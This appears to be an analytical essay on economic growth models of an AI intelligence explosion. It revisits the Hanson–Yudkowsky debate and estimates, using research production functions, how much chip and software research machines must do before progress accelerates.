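Hanson prefers the outside view. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping usually give more accurate and less optimistic answers if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan the trip in detail. Hanson applied this approach to future growth in a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes at length. He counted perhaps four earlier transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their statistics he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month.

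In another post from the same debate, Hanson warned that new abstractions are easy to invent, and he wanted people to test them on familiar problems before relying on them for distant ones. Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent apply this to chips. The opponent says that anyone can count transistors, but asks who measures "difficulty" or "knowledge", and how many other hidden curves would give a different answer.

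Hanson had already made a related complaint about Moravec's equations in a mailing-list reply of November 1999. Hanson argued that people can write down many equations, some with singularities and some without, and that the best guide to choosing among them is how well they explain past economic growth. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each factor of production, but increasing every factor together may still bring increasing returns. Hanson thought the important question was whether computers would tip the balance between diminishing and increasing returns. He left that open, so his preference for tested equations did not commit him to a fixed hardware trend. When Yudkowsky published dy/dt = e^y in 2008, Hanson commented that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. The model has no capital or saving, for example.

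Yudkowsky answers the imaginary opponent with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow thinking at least a million times as fast. At that speed, a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as many years' thinking as separate the birth of Socrates from the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if engineers who thought that fast still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

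That argument is persuasive against a completely fixed trend, but we can infer little from it about engineers who think two or ten times as fast. It also applies only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

"Difficulty" is also easier to measure than the imaginary opponent suggests. Economists can compare research effort with the progress it produced, which is how Jones estimated diminishing returns for chips. Such estimates come entirely from human researchers, so they meet Hanson's demand for a test on familiar cases, but they can't show that the same relation holds for much faster researchers.

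The outside view also depends on which past cases are chosen, and Yudkowsky complains that everyone who uses it chooses different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the great economic transitions, and someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The choice matters even within computing, because single-processor speed stopped following its growth trend in 2004, while transistor density continued to follow its own.

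Hanson's growth model has the economy doubling every 18 months after machines replace workers, but his outside view, a comparison with earlier transitions, gives a doubling time of a month or less. The outside view therefore doesn't support the model's price path. Anyone who trusts the comparison should expect something missing from the model to make growth much faster, and faster hardware research is an obvious candidate.

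### Factors that a model leaves out

Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's scenario used all the computing power to run more minds. The same computing power could instead run faster, larger or better-designed minds, and the scenario seemed to Yudkowsky to imply that these uses would bring little. He expected running more minds to be the least productive of the four.

Commenting on a draft of the paper, Hanson said that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought they were negligible. He argued that modellers can reasonably neglect important factors and usually have no choice. Yudkowsky accepted this, but answered that all the missing factors would raise growth, so omitting them predictably made the estimates too low.

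Hanson is right about what a model commits its author to, and in 1998 he had already called the version with external technology more of a lower bound. But his reply does not make the estimate less biased. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached the same view of the bias's direction in his survey *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He observed that technology in Hanson's model does not improve faster when the economy grows faster, and that including this effect would speed up the transition.

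But other omissions, such as physical limits on chips, could lower growth. In Hanson's formula, growth after the switch is 45% a year if computer prices halve every two years. It rises to 86% if machine engineers make prices halve every year, and falls to 25% if prices halve only every four years. Yudkowsky is right that faster engineers raise growth above what it would otherwise be. But whether 45% is too low also depends on what else happens to chips, and he has less evidence about that.

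### Kurzweil and rising difficulty

Chips may get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers get better at improving them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, seemed to suggest this when Yudkowsky questioned him about a graph. The graph extended Moore's law on the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, to the point where one was a billion times as powerful. Kurzweil first answered that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's law going, and he brought up rising difficulty when Yudkowsky pressed him. Yudkowsky notes that this was an off-the-cuff answer, and that it would be unfair to let it stand for his debate with Hanson.

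Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to β = 1 in the research production function, which means that each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If engineers also become twice as fast with each doubling, the next one still takes 18 months, and a fixed trend would be exactly right.

The historical record is strong evidence against this. Human engineers didn't get faster, so if β were 1, the industry would have needed to at least double its research effort for every doubling of its chips. Doublings every two years from 1971 to 2010 would have required effort to rise more than 700,000-fold, but Jones found an 18-fold rise. In Yudkowsky's paper, the researcher Carl Shulman makes the same point by observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people. With Jones's β of 0.2 and a fixed number of engineers, Yudkowsky's doublings would still all happen within a finite period, about 42 months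 instead of 36.

Yudkowsky's own version of this argument is slightly too strong. He says that any regular curve of difficulty that prevents an explosion would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers made less than exponential progress. That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it grew, so steady progress is compatible with some increase in difficulty. We can rule out an increase as steep as Kurzweil's only because research effort grew modestly.

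Improving hardware could still become more steeply difficult later. Yudkowsky thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that happened just as AI systems began to do the research. The timing may not be so surprising, because advanced AI needs advanced chips, which are closer to their physical limits. Even then, as he says, faster researchers would quickly make whatever improvements were left.

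Kurzweil later replaced his fixed exponential trend with a model that Sandberg describes, in which knowledge feeds back into technology while the resources available for computing grow at a rate set from outside. Growth in that model is already faster than exponential. Sandberg asks why knowledge shouldn't increase those resources too, and finds that any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. This is the same objection Yudkowsky makes to a fixed price path, applied to the resources available for computing.

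### Better tools and culture

Human engineers have become faster over time because their tools and culture have kept improving. They design chips on computers, use software that other people wrote on earlier chips, and learn from a much larger body of knowledge than their predecessors had. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter during the 2008 debate, argued that Moore's law already included this feedback. If so, the historical trend already reflects computers helping to design computers, and progress need not rise above that trend when they do more of the work.

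In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, because computing power was not holding the engineers back. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, six extra doublings of speed would make progress 64 times as fast.

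A commenter who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, thought that computing power mattered much more than this. Chip designers relied on physical simulations, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed no speedup in developing new manufacturing processes, where much of the work required physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on such simulations.

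If tools already matter this much, faster engineers still accelerate progress, but by less. Suppose the pace of research depends equally on the speed of the engineers and the speed of their computers, so that doubling either one raises the pace by 41% and doubling both doubles it. Progress has been steady even though computers kept improving, so rising difficulty must have cancelled the 41% gain from each doubling of computer speed. When the engineers speed up as well, each doubling brings a net gain of 41%, and the next one takes 71% as long. The doublings then take 61 months in total instead of 36. The old trend would continue unchanged only if human thinking contributed nothing to the pace of research.

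This calculation assumes that the gains continue, and Hanson doubted that they usually do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) opens with his account of tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but such bursts tend to run out, and by his count no more than three have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Douglas Engelbart came closest to producing such a burst deliberately. In the 1960s his team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

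Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools did not make his team fast enough at producing further tools, because the people using them still thought at human speed. The case fits both his account and Hanson's. A team of fast machine engineers would escape the limit Yudkowsky describes, but it would still need the many small insights Hanson describes, some of which come from using a product over a long time.

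### Why Yudkowsky expected hardware to matter little

Yudkowsky never thought that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own intelligence, would depend on Moore's law. In the 2008 post where he derived dy/dt = e^y, he called Moore's law "a red herring" that he used because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. In 2013 he still expected better algorithms to matter much more than speed, remarking that humans did not come to dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons.

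Yudkowsky also expected an AI system to choose the investments that it could repeat most quickly. An investment that improves its abilities by 0.1% in an hour, if the gain can be reinvested every hour, multiplies them more than 6,000-fold in a year. That is better than an investment that multiplies them by 100 over the same year. New chips require factories and long waits, whereas an AI system could start using improved code almost at once. He therefore expected it to improve its software before waiting for the next generation of hardware.

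## Growth when hardware progress depends on research

Yudkowsky wanted a model in which machine intelligence can affect hardware progress. Hanson's paper contains one, a short variation in which computers get cheaper because people build and use more of them. Economists have since measured how progress in chips depends on research, so we can also estimate what happens when machines do some or all of that research.

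### Learning by doing

In Hanson's variation, general technology A rises with all the output the economy has ever produced, and the computer price P falls with all past use of computers:

A ∝ (total past output)^φ and P ∝ (total past computer use)^−ψ.

Economists call this learning by doing. When a quantity has grown steadily for a long time, its running total grows at the same rate. General technology therefore grows at φ × g, where g is the growth rate of output. The price falls at ψ times the growth rate of computer capital M, which is g + f as before, so f = ψ × (g + f). Putting both into the growth formula gives

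g = a × g_H / (1 − b − φ − c / (1 − ψ)).

Population growth, g_H, is the only remaining outside source of growth. Each term subtracted in the denominator represents a feedback: output funds more capital, production improves technology, and computer use makes computers cheaper.

Hanson sets φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because these values reproduce the growth rates of his main model before the switch. He then slightly lowers the human share, *a*, and raises the computer share by the same amount.

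| Human labour share | Doubling time with an external price path | Doubling time with learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 15 years | 8 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 14 years | no steady growth |

At 0.24 the denominator is negative, and growth keeps accelerating. The result is so sensitive because dividing by 1 − ψ multiplies the computers' share by nine. Moving one percentage point of output share from people to computers lowers the denominator by 0.09, and it started at only 0.087.

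Hanson's 13-month doubling time is also sensitive to rounding. It comes from the unrounded exponents, 0.2321 and 0.8894, and rises to 14.6 months with the two-digit values he prints. Nobody can measure such exponents to three decimal places, so the figure shows little more than that growth would be very fast.

In Hanson's version with many kinds of jobs, computers do 7.4% of the jobs at the starting shares. With learning by doing, steady growth would end when they did 11%. The 11% figure assumes that experience caused the entire fall in computer prices. If half of the fall had some other cause that continued regardless, ψ would be 0.44, and computers would have to do about 55% of the jobs before runaway growth began.

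Computer prices in this model now depend on how many computers the economy uses, but the model does not include research. Engineers who think a thousand times as fast as people would therefore make computers cheaper only if they led the economy to use more of them. Past data may not show whether experience or research made computers cheaper, because production and research spending both rose over time.

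### The research behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results in several industries. Jones's estimate for chips, including the 18-fold rise in research effort, comes from this work.

The 18-fold figure is based on research spending rather than a headcount. In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divide the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of such people the money could have hired. Without this step, rising salaries would look like more research. The method also partly corrects for talent, since less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the total.

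Deciding which spending counts is harder, because companies such as Samsung also research many other products. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the fraction of its patents that concern semiconductors, research effort rises only 8-fold between 1971 and 2014, compared with 26-fold on a broader measure. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

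Assuming λ = 1, the main estimate of β is 0.2, while the 8-fold measure gives 0.14 and the 26-fold measure gives 0.22. With λ = 0.75, the main estimate drops to about 0.15, but the ratio of λ to β remains 5. Because this ratio determines whether research by machines can become self-reinforcing, not knowing λ matters less than one might expect. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 partly because economists do not agree on a better value and partly because they expect less duplication when research expands gradually.

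A β of 0.2 is low compared with most measures of crop yields, for which the same method gives values between 2.5 and 7.2. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly because the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry kept adding them because better chips were valuable in so many uses.

The true value of β for chips may be higher than 0.2. The spending data include a laboratory's computers at cost, but the same money bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971. If computers did a tenth of the research throughout that period, effective research effort grew by about 10.5% a year instead of 7%, and β is 0.3. Chip density is also an imperfect measure of hardware quality, Q, because the number of AI researchers that a budget can run depends on computing performance per dollar.

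### What the steady trend concealed

With a fixed research workforce, Moore's law would have slowed from the start. If hardware initially improves by 35% a year and β is 0.2, the research production function gives

Q = (1 + 0.07 × t)^5,

with t in years. Growth falls to 21% a year after ten years and to 15% after twenty. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, hardware would have become about a thousand times better. At a constant 35% a year, it became more than three million times better.

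A modeller who extends the historical trend therefore also assumes, usually without saying so, that research effort will keep doubling every ten years. It can't do so indefinitely if all the researchers are human. In Hanson's economy, population grows by 1.5% a year. Once the fraction of people who do chip research stopped rising, hardware progress would gradually settle at 1.5% / 0.2, or 7.5% a year. Making hardware progress depend on research can lower the forecast as well as raise it, and would probably lower it if there were no machine researchers.

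### When chips run their own designers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on chips, run on those chips, and have a fixed budget. When hardware quality doubles, the same money runs twice as much research, so R is proportional to Q. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2,

dQ/dt = 0.35 × Q^1.8.

The exponent is above 1, so the equation has a finite-time singularity at t = 1 / (0.35 × 0.8), or about 3.6 years.

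| Hardware quality, relative to the start | Fixed human workforce | Human workforce growing by 7% a year | AI researchers running on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 4.6 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 | 7.4 years | 5.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,024 | 43 years | 20 years | just under 3.6 years |

Each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's 36-month series has the same structure, but assumes no diminishing returns and starts from a faster trend.

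The 3.6-year figure is an extreme case, mainly because the calculation assumes that AI systems match the whole human research workforce on the first day. If they instead initially add only 1% to human research effort, and the human workforce keeps growing by 7% a year, the singularity comes after about 17 years. Hardware progress would look almost ordinary for roughly the first decade.

The value of λ also affects the date. Halving λ doubles the time to 7.1 years if the ratio of λ to β stays at 5, the value that fits the chip data. Duplicated work delays the singularity in these equations but doesn't prevent it.

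The calculation also assumes that every computer is immediately replaced with the newest model, and it leaves out factories, experiments and physical limits. It extends β far beyond the evidence, because the data cover only an 18-fold rise in research effort, which the AI researchers would exceed after 3.2 years, before most of the explosion has happened. Only the assumption of a fixed budget slows growth, since the owners of such productive researchers would probably want to buy more chips.

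Hanson's model behaves in much the same way if this equation is added. After machines replace workers, the supply of machine labour grows at g + f, where g is the growth rate of output and f is the rate at which computer prices fall. If chip research receives a constant fraction of that labour, f must equal five times g + f. This is impossible when g and f are both positive, so no steady growth rate exists and progress accelerates. Hanson's 45% growth after the switch therefore depends on leaving research out of the model.

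### Partial automation

Machines need not do all the research for this to happen. Let f now stand for the fraction of research that machines do. More exactly, f is the exponent on machine effort in a Cobb-Douglas combination with human effort:

R = (human effort)^(1−f) × (machine effort)^f.

A doubling of machine effort then raises total research effort by a factor of 2^f. With f = 0.2, that is 15%.

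The chip industry has needed research effort to grow by 7% a year to keep hardware improving by 35% a year. If machines do a fifth of the research, and their effort grows by 35% a year because the chips improve, they supply that 7% on their own. Moore's law could then continue with no growth in the human workforce or the budget. If machines do more than a fifth of the research, progress accelerates. In general, the threshold for the machines' share is β / λ.

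An explosion can still be decades away after the threshold is passed. With human effort and spending held fixed, the singularity comes after 57 years if machines do 25% of chip research, after 9.5 years if they do half, and after 3.6 years if they do all of it.

Machines can also speed up progress without reaching the threshold. If they do 10% of the research and total spending on research keeps growing by 7% a year, hardware progress eventually rises from 35% to 70% a year. But it takes about 16 years to get halfway there, so a small change in the growth rate soon after automation begins would be a poor guide to the eventual effect.

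### Several technologies at once

An AI research workforce also grows when better software lets the same chips run more AI systems, and when a richer economy buys more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in their model of a network of research sectors. They distinguish technological feedback between sectors from economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

A simplified version of the model with three technologies (chips, software and general technology) shows how the condition for explosive growth works. Suppose that machines do 10% of the work everywhere, in research and in ordinary production, and that the supply of AI labour grows by 10% while the number of human workers stays the same. Total research effort then rises by 1%. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much further growth in AI labour this produces.

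- **Chips:** λ/β is 5, so 1% more research effort supports 5% better chips.
- **Software:** If λ/β is 1, it supports 1% better software.
- **General technology:** With β at 3, it supports an improvement of a third of a percent. Output then rises by half a percent, because a richer economy also accumulates more capital. (This assumes that capital's share of output is one third.)
- **Production:** AI labour does a tenth of the jobs, so 10% more of it adds another 1% to output once capital has caught up.

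If spending on AI rises in proportion to output, these contributions add up to 7.5%. The original 10% rise in AI labour has produced a smaller one, so the feedback fades. If machines did 20% of the work, the same rise would produce a further 15%, and growth would accelerate. As a formula, growth explodes if

5 × f_chips + 1 × f_software + 0.5 × f_general + 1 × f_production > 1,

where each f is the fraction of that work that machines do.

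Davidson and colleagues report that an explosion requires machines to do 20% of the work if they contribute only to hardware research, 17% if they contribute to hardware and software research, and 13% if they contribute in every sector. The reduced version gives the same percentages, as 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7.5. Hardware supplies two thirds of the total feedback because chips have shown only mild diminishing returns. These thresholds therefore depend mostly on one estimate of β for chips.

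| Estimate of research effort in chips | β | Chip research only | Chip and software research | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending weighted by semiconductor patents | 0.14 | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Main estimate | 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Broader measure of spending | 0.22 | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Main estimate, if computers already did a tenth of the research | 0.3 | 30% | 23% | 17% |

These thresholds stay well below full automation across the whole range. They would rise much more if chips approached physical limits, because the past value of β would no longer apply. If β for chips were 3, similar to the estimate for the whole economy, hardware progress alone could not sustain an acceleration, even if machines did all chip research.

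In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations reach a singularity within six years. In the reduced version, the software term equals exactly 1, the boundary between steady and explosive growth, and the other sectors add 0.33, which raises the total above it. If the assumed λ/β for software were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not explode.

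Forethought, a research organisation, had earlier estimated how likely each feedback is to be able to sustain accelerating AI progress by itself once AI systems do the research. Its rough estimates were 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to build more chips. Forethought's article drew on mathematical work in progress by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors. The 65% estimate for chip technology is cautious compared with the historical record, since full automation would be five times the 20% threshold. Some caution is reasonable, because one can't tell from that record how close chips are to their limits.

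### When machines do only part of the work

All of these thresholds assume that abundant machine effort can make up for scarce human effort. With the Cobb-Douglas form and f = 0.2, a million times as much machine effort raises total research effort 16-fold, however small the human effort is. If some tasks are essential and machines can't do them, the increase may reach a limit well below that. Aghion and colleagues found that such tasks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates part of the production of ideas.

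Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. As machine effort multiplies, the remaining human tasks increasingly limit research, but there are also fewer of them, and the outcome depends on which change is faster. A single threshold such as 13% is therefore less useful as a warning sign. If tasks are strong complements, machines may take over more than 13% of them without any acceleration, and progress may depend on how quickly they take over the rest.

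The fraction is also hard to observe. It measures how much research effort would rise with more machine effort, which may differ greatly from the share of hours or lines of code that machines contribute. A program that writes half of a laboratory's code adds much less than half to its research if the laboratory spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

### Models that follow the investment

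Two earlier models make hardware progress depend on research and describe the path to full automation in more detail. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) treats AI capability as the result of computing and better algorithms, and lets AI systems gradually take over the research that improves both. Davidson expected most of the acceleration to come from this research, but did not derive firms' investment from expected profits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment more fully, through a hypothetical planner who divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximise the value of consumption over time. AI automates more tasks as computing grows, which raises output and the return on further investment. Rapid expansion of chip production is costly in the model, and users can set limits on hardware efficiency. Greenblatt, who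 reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, thought it represented the reinvestment of AI earnings in chip factories better than Davidson's framework. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho take *GATE*'s results as support for much larger investments in AI, and report that growth surged more easily than they had expected. But *GATE* leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, and it treats research on hardware and software as something the planner buys, so the same research budget has the same effect whether it pays for many slow researchers or a few fast ones.

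## Faster researchers compared with more researchers

The models described so far combine all research into one quantity, R, so a hundred researchers at normal speed count the same as ten who think ten times as fast. But the two groups would not make equal progress, and using separate symbols for number and speed shows how large the difference is.

### Where speed enters the equation

Take a laboratory of N researchers who think at human speed. In a short stretch of their own working time, dτ, they improve hardware by

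dQ = δ × N^λ × Q^(1−β) × dτ.

Now let all of them think v times as fast, and suppose that everything they need, including experiments and tools, speeds up with them. They notice no change, and the equation still holds in their own time. But each calendar year now contains v years of that time, so dτ = v × dt and

dQ/dt = δ × v × N^λ × Q^(1−β).

Research progress is proportional to researchers' speed and to their number raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, making researchers ten times faster gives ten times the progress, while having ten times as many gives about three times the progress. Matching a tenfold speedup would then take a hundred times as many researchers, and matching a thousandfold speedup would take a million times as many.

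The common shortcut is to set R = v × N, where v is the researchers' speed and N is their number, and raise the product to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold speedup then produces only about a threefold gain. The shortcut causes no error if λ is 1, as in Solomonoff's equations, so it matters little that Ord describes that model with faster researchers instead of more of them.

The formula also helps compare ways to use a fixed amount of computing. If it can run either a hundred researchers at normal speed or one researcher at a hundred times normal speed, the single fast researcher makes ten times as much progress when λ is 0.5. This assumes that chips can run one mind that fast and that one mind can master all the specialities of the hundred researchers.

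### Discoveries that must follow one another

Yudkowsky bases his argument for speed on what he calls serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. Such a chain takes less time if people think faster, but not if there are more of them. Similarly, a fast computer processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the slow ones can't always do the work of the fast one.

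Computers can perform very long sequences of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that people talking nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would make about 10^12 remarks in sequence. A 2013 processor performs about 10^14 steps in a day, though each step is very simple.

He also points out that Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it had not yet made. Shulman suggested another reason: Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

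Yudkowsky informally ranked better-designed minds above larger and faster ones, and expected the least from running more minds. His evidence against quantity includes a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people in 62 moves, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. But the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading its discussions during the game.

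Yudkowsky's other evidence is that science seemed to change the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. A low λ would explain this, but so would a high β, because each discovery may have become harder. He mentions both possibilities and suspects that the main cause is the way people organise science, which AI systems need not copy. If he is right, λ could be higher for AI researchers than for human ones, and faster researchers would have less of an advantage over more researchers.

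### Evidence on λ

Long-run growth data cannot determine λ for the whole economy, just as they cannot for chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lowers its β for the American economy from 3.1 to 2.4 when it changes λ from 1 to 0.75, and both pairs of values fit the same history.

Economists have also tried to estimate the exponent on research input directly, often by comparing research spending with patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.56. Ten times the research input would multiply output by 1.26 at the lowest estimate and by 3.6 at the highest. Patents are a poor measure of progress, since one may protect a new kind of transistor and another a minor change to a chip's package.

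Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many such studies because the individual results varied too much to show the size of the effect. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, interprets their analysis as showing fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. On that reading, λ is unlikely to be 1 but could fall anywhere in a wide range below it.

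Forecasters have therefore had to choose a number. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say they know of no good evidence on the question.

A constant λ may be the wrong description when the number of researchers becomes very large. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Yet any constant λ above zero implies that some number of engineers would be enough.

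Trammell adds a ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, set by "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 researchers and machines supply a million. The extra 990,000 contribute nothing until someone raises the ceiling, which is itself a research problem. If the ceiling rises as quickly as the supply of researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen. Faster thinking would still help, because the 10,000 researchers who can usefully work would finish their sequential steps sooner.

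AI systems differ from people in ways that could raise or lower the ceiling. Copies don't need years of training and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace human teams. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

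Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how well research can run in parallel, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and compare their progress over a fixed period. Historical data can't separate duplicated work from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, but this comparison could, because all the groups would start from the same level of technology. The experiment would measure λ only for AI agents, but that is the value needed for growth models of machine intelligence.

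### When cheaper chips buy copies

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Moore's law assumes that better chips make the engineers think faster. But single-processor speed fell off its trend in 2004, and chips have since improved mostly by doing more things at once. A laboratory that buys twice as much computing can run twice as many AI researchers, but it can't necessarily make each of them think twice as fast.

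Extra hardware can still add some speed, because a computer can work on parts of a single thought in parallel. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that early AI systems would waste many sequential steps, and that better algorithms or more hardware would then make them much faster, though this speedup might happen only once.

The difference between speed and copies can change the forecast a great deal. Take again the case in which AI systems do all chip research on a fixed budget, with hardware initially improving by 35% a year. If better chips make the researchers faster, v rises in proportion to Q and

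dQ/dt = 0.35 × Q^(2−β).

If better chips buy more copies, N rises in proportion to Q and

dQ/dt = 0.35 × Q^(1+λ−β).

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the second equation again gives a singularity after about 7.1 years, but the first gives one after 1 / (0.35 × 0.9), or about 3.2 years. If the doublings from each improvement are split equally between speed and copies, the singularity comes after 4.4 years.

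| λ | β | Singularity if better chips buy speed | Singularity if better chips buy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.0 years | 14.3 years |

All four rows have a λ/β of 5, so they fit the historical record of chips equally well. The date barely changes down the speed column but quadruples down the copies column. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

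For other technologies, the choice between speed and copies can decide whether progress accelerates. Adding copies produces self-sustaining acceleration if λ/β is above 1, while speeding up researchers produces it if β is below 1. Past growth gives an estimate of λ/β but not of β alone, so checking the second condition also requires knowing λ. For example, if λ/β is 0.8, adding copies is not enough. Researchers who speed up as the technology improves would still produce self-sustaining acceleration if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, but not if λ is 1 and β is 1.25.

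A low λ is usually a reason to expect less from AI researchers, but it is a reason to expect more when the ratio is known and the gains go into speed. In that case, a low λ means that slow progress in the past came more from duplicated work and less from ideas running out.

### What a single labour quantity leaves out

Most models of AI research treat better technology as a larger workforce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how many copies of an AI researcher the available computing power can run, a number that rises as algorithms improve. The penalty for parallel work then applies to every gain. If a better algorithm made each copy faster instead, this method would understate the benefit.

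Differences in researcher quality cause a deeper problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if a single quantity measures all research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it does seem so, because adding more students doesn't help if they all miss the same idea.

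In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. Improving only efficiency eventually stops helping because people still have to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli tests this condition against data. But the model still doesn't distinguish faster AI systems from more of them, because doubling a system's speed and adding a second copy both count as doubling efficiency.

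Ord makes a related criticism of models in which AI labour equals computing multiplied by efficiency. These models describe what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the supply of researchers grows very quickly but no researcher becomes more intelligent. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. The bound holds only if the rest of the model is right. For example, if the ceiling that Trammell describes exists, the labour explosion could be slower than the equations imply.

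Converting quality into an equivalent number of workers can still be reasonable. Davidson and Houlden say that an improvement in capability has doubled "software" if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition doesn't require that the extra copies could make the same discoveries. But the right conversion rate is hard to find, especially for systems much more capable than any researcher people have observed.

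### Models that keep speed and number apart

Davidson and Houlden separate speed from number when they estimate how much AI systems would accelerate software research on the day the systems took it over. They suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and think 30 times as fast. The computing available for experiments stays the same, so they give research labour an exponent of 0.5. The gain from speed is then 30^0.5, or about 5.5. For the gain from number, they also multiply the exponent by the parallel penalty of 0.6, which gives 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Together, the two gains make progress 15 times as fast.

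Labour has increased 900-fold in this example. If all of it came from extra copies, the same exponents would give a speedup of about 8, and if all of it came from speed, the speedup would be 30. (Davidson and Houlden use 8 as the central value in their forecast, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.)

After that first day, their model converts faster thinking back into an equivalent number of copies. With their exponents, doubling speed should count as having about 3.2 times as many copies. They don't calculate this conversion separately, but include thinking speed in a rough upward adjustment for improvements made after an AI model's initial training. The forecast therefore keeps only part of its original distinction between faster thinking and more copies.

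Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, similarly distinguishes "serial researcher uplift", the factor by which each researcher's effective output rises, from the speedup of research as a whole. He estimates how much AI has helped researchers at Anthropic. Because progress also depends on computing, he calculates the overall speedup by raising the uplift to the power 0.55, using a formula from Greenblatt. Doubling the pace of research then requires each researcher to become about 3.5 times as productive. If λ were 0.5, getting the same result from extra staff would take about 12 times as many people.

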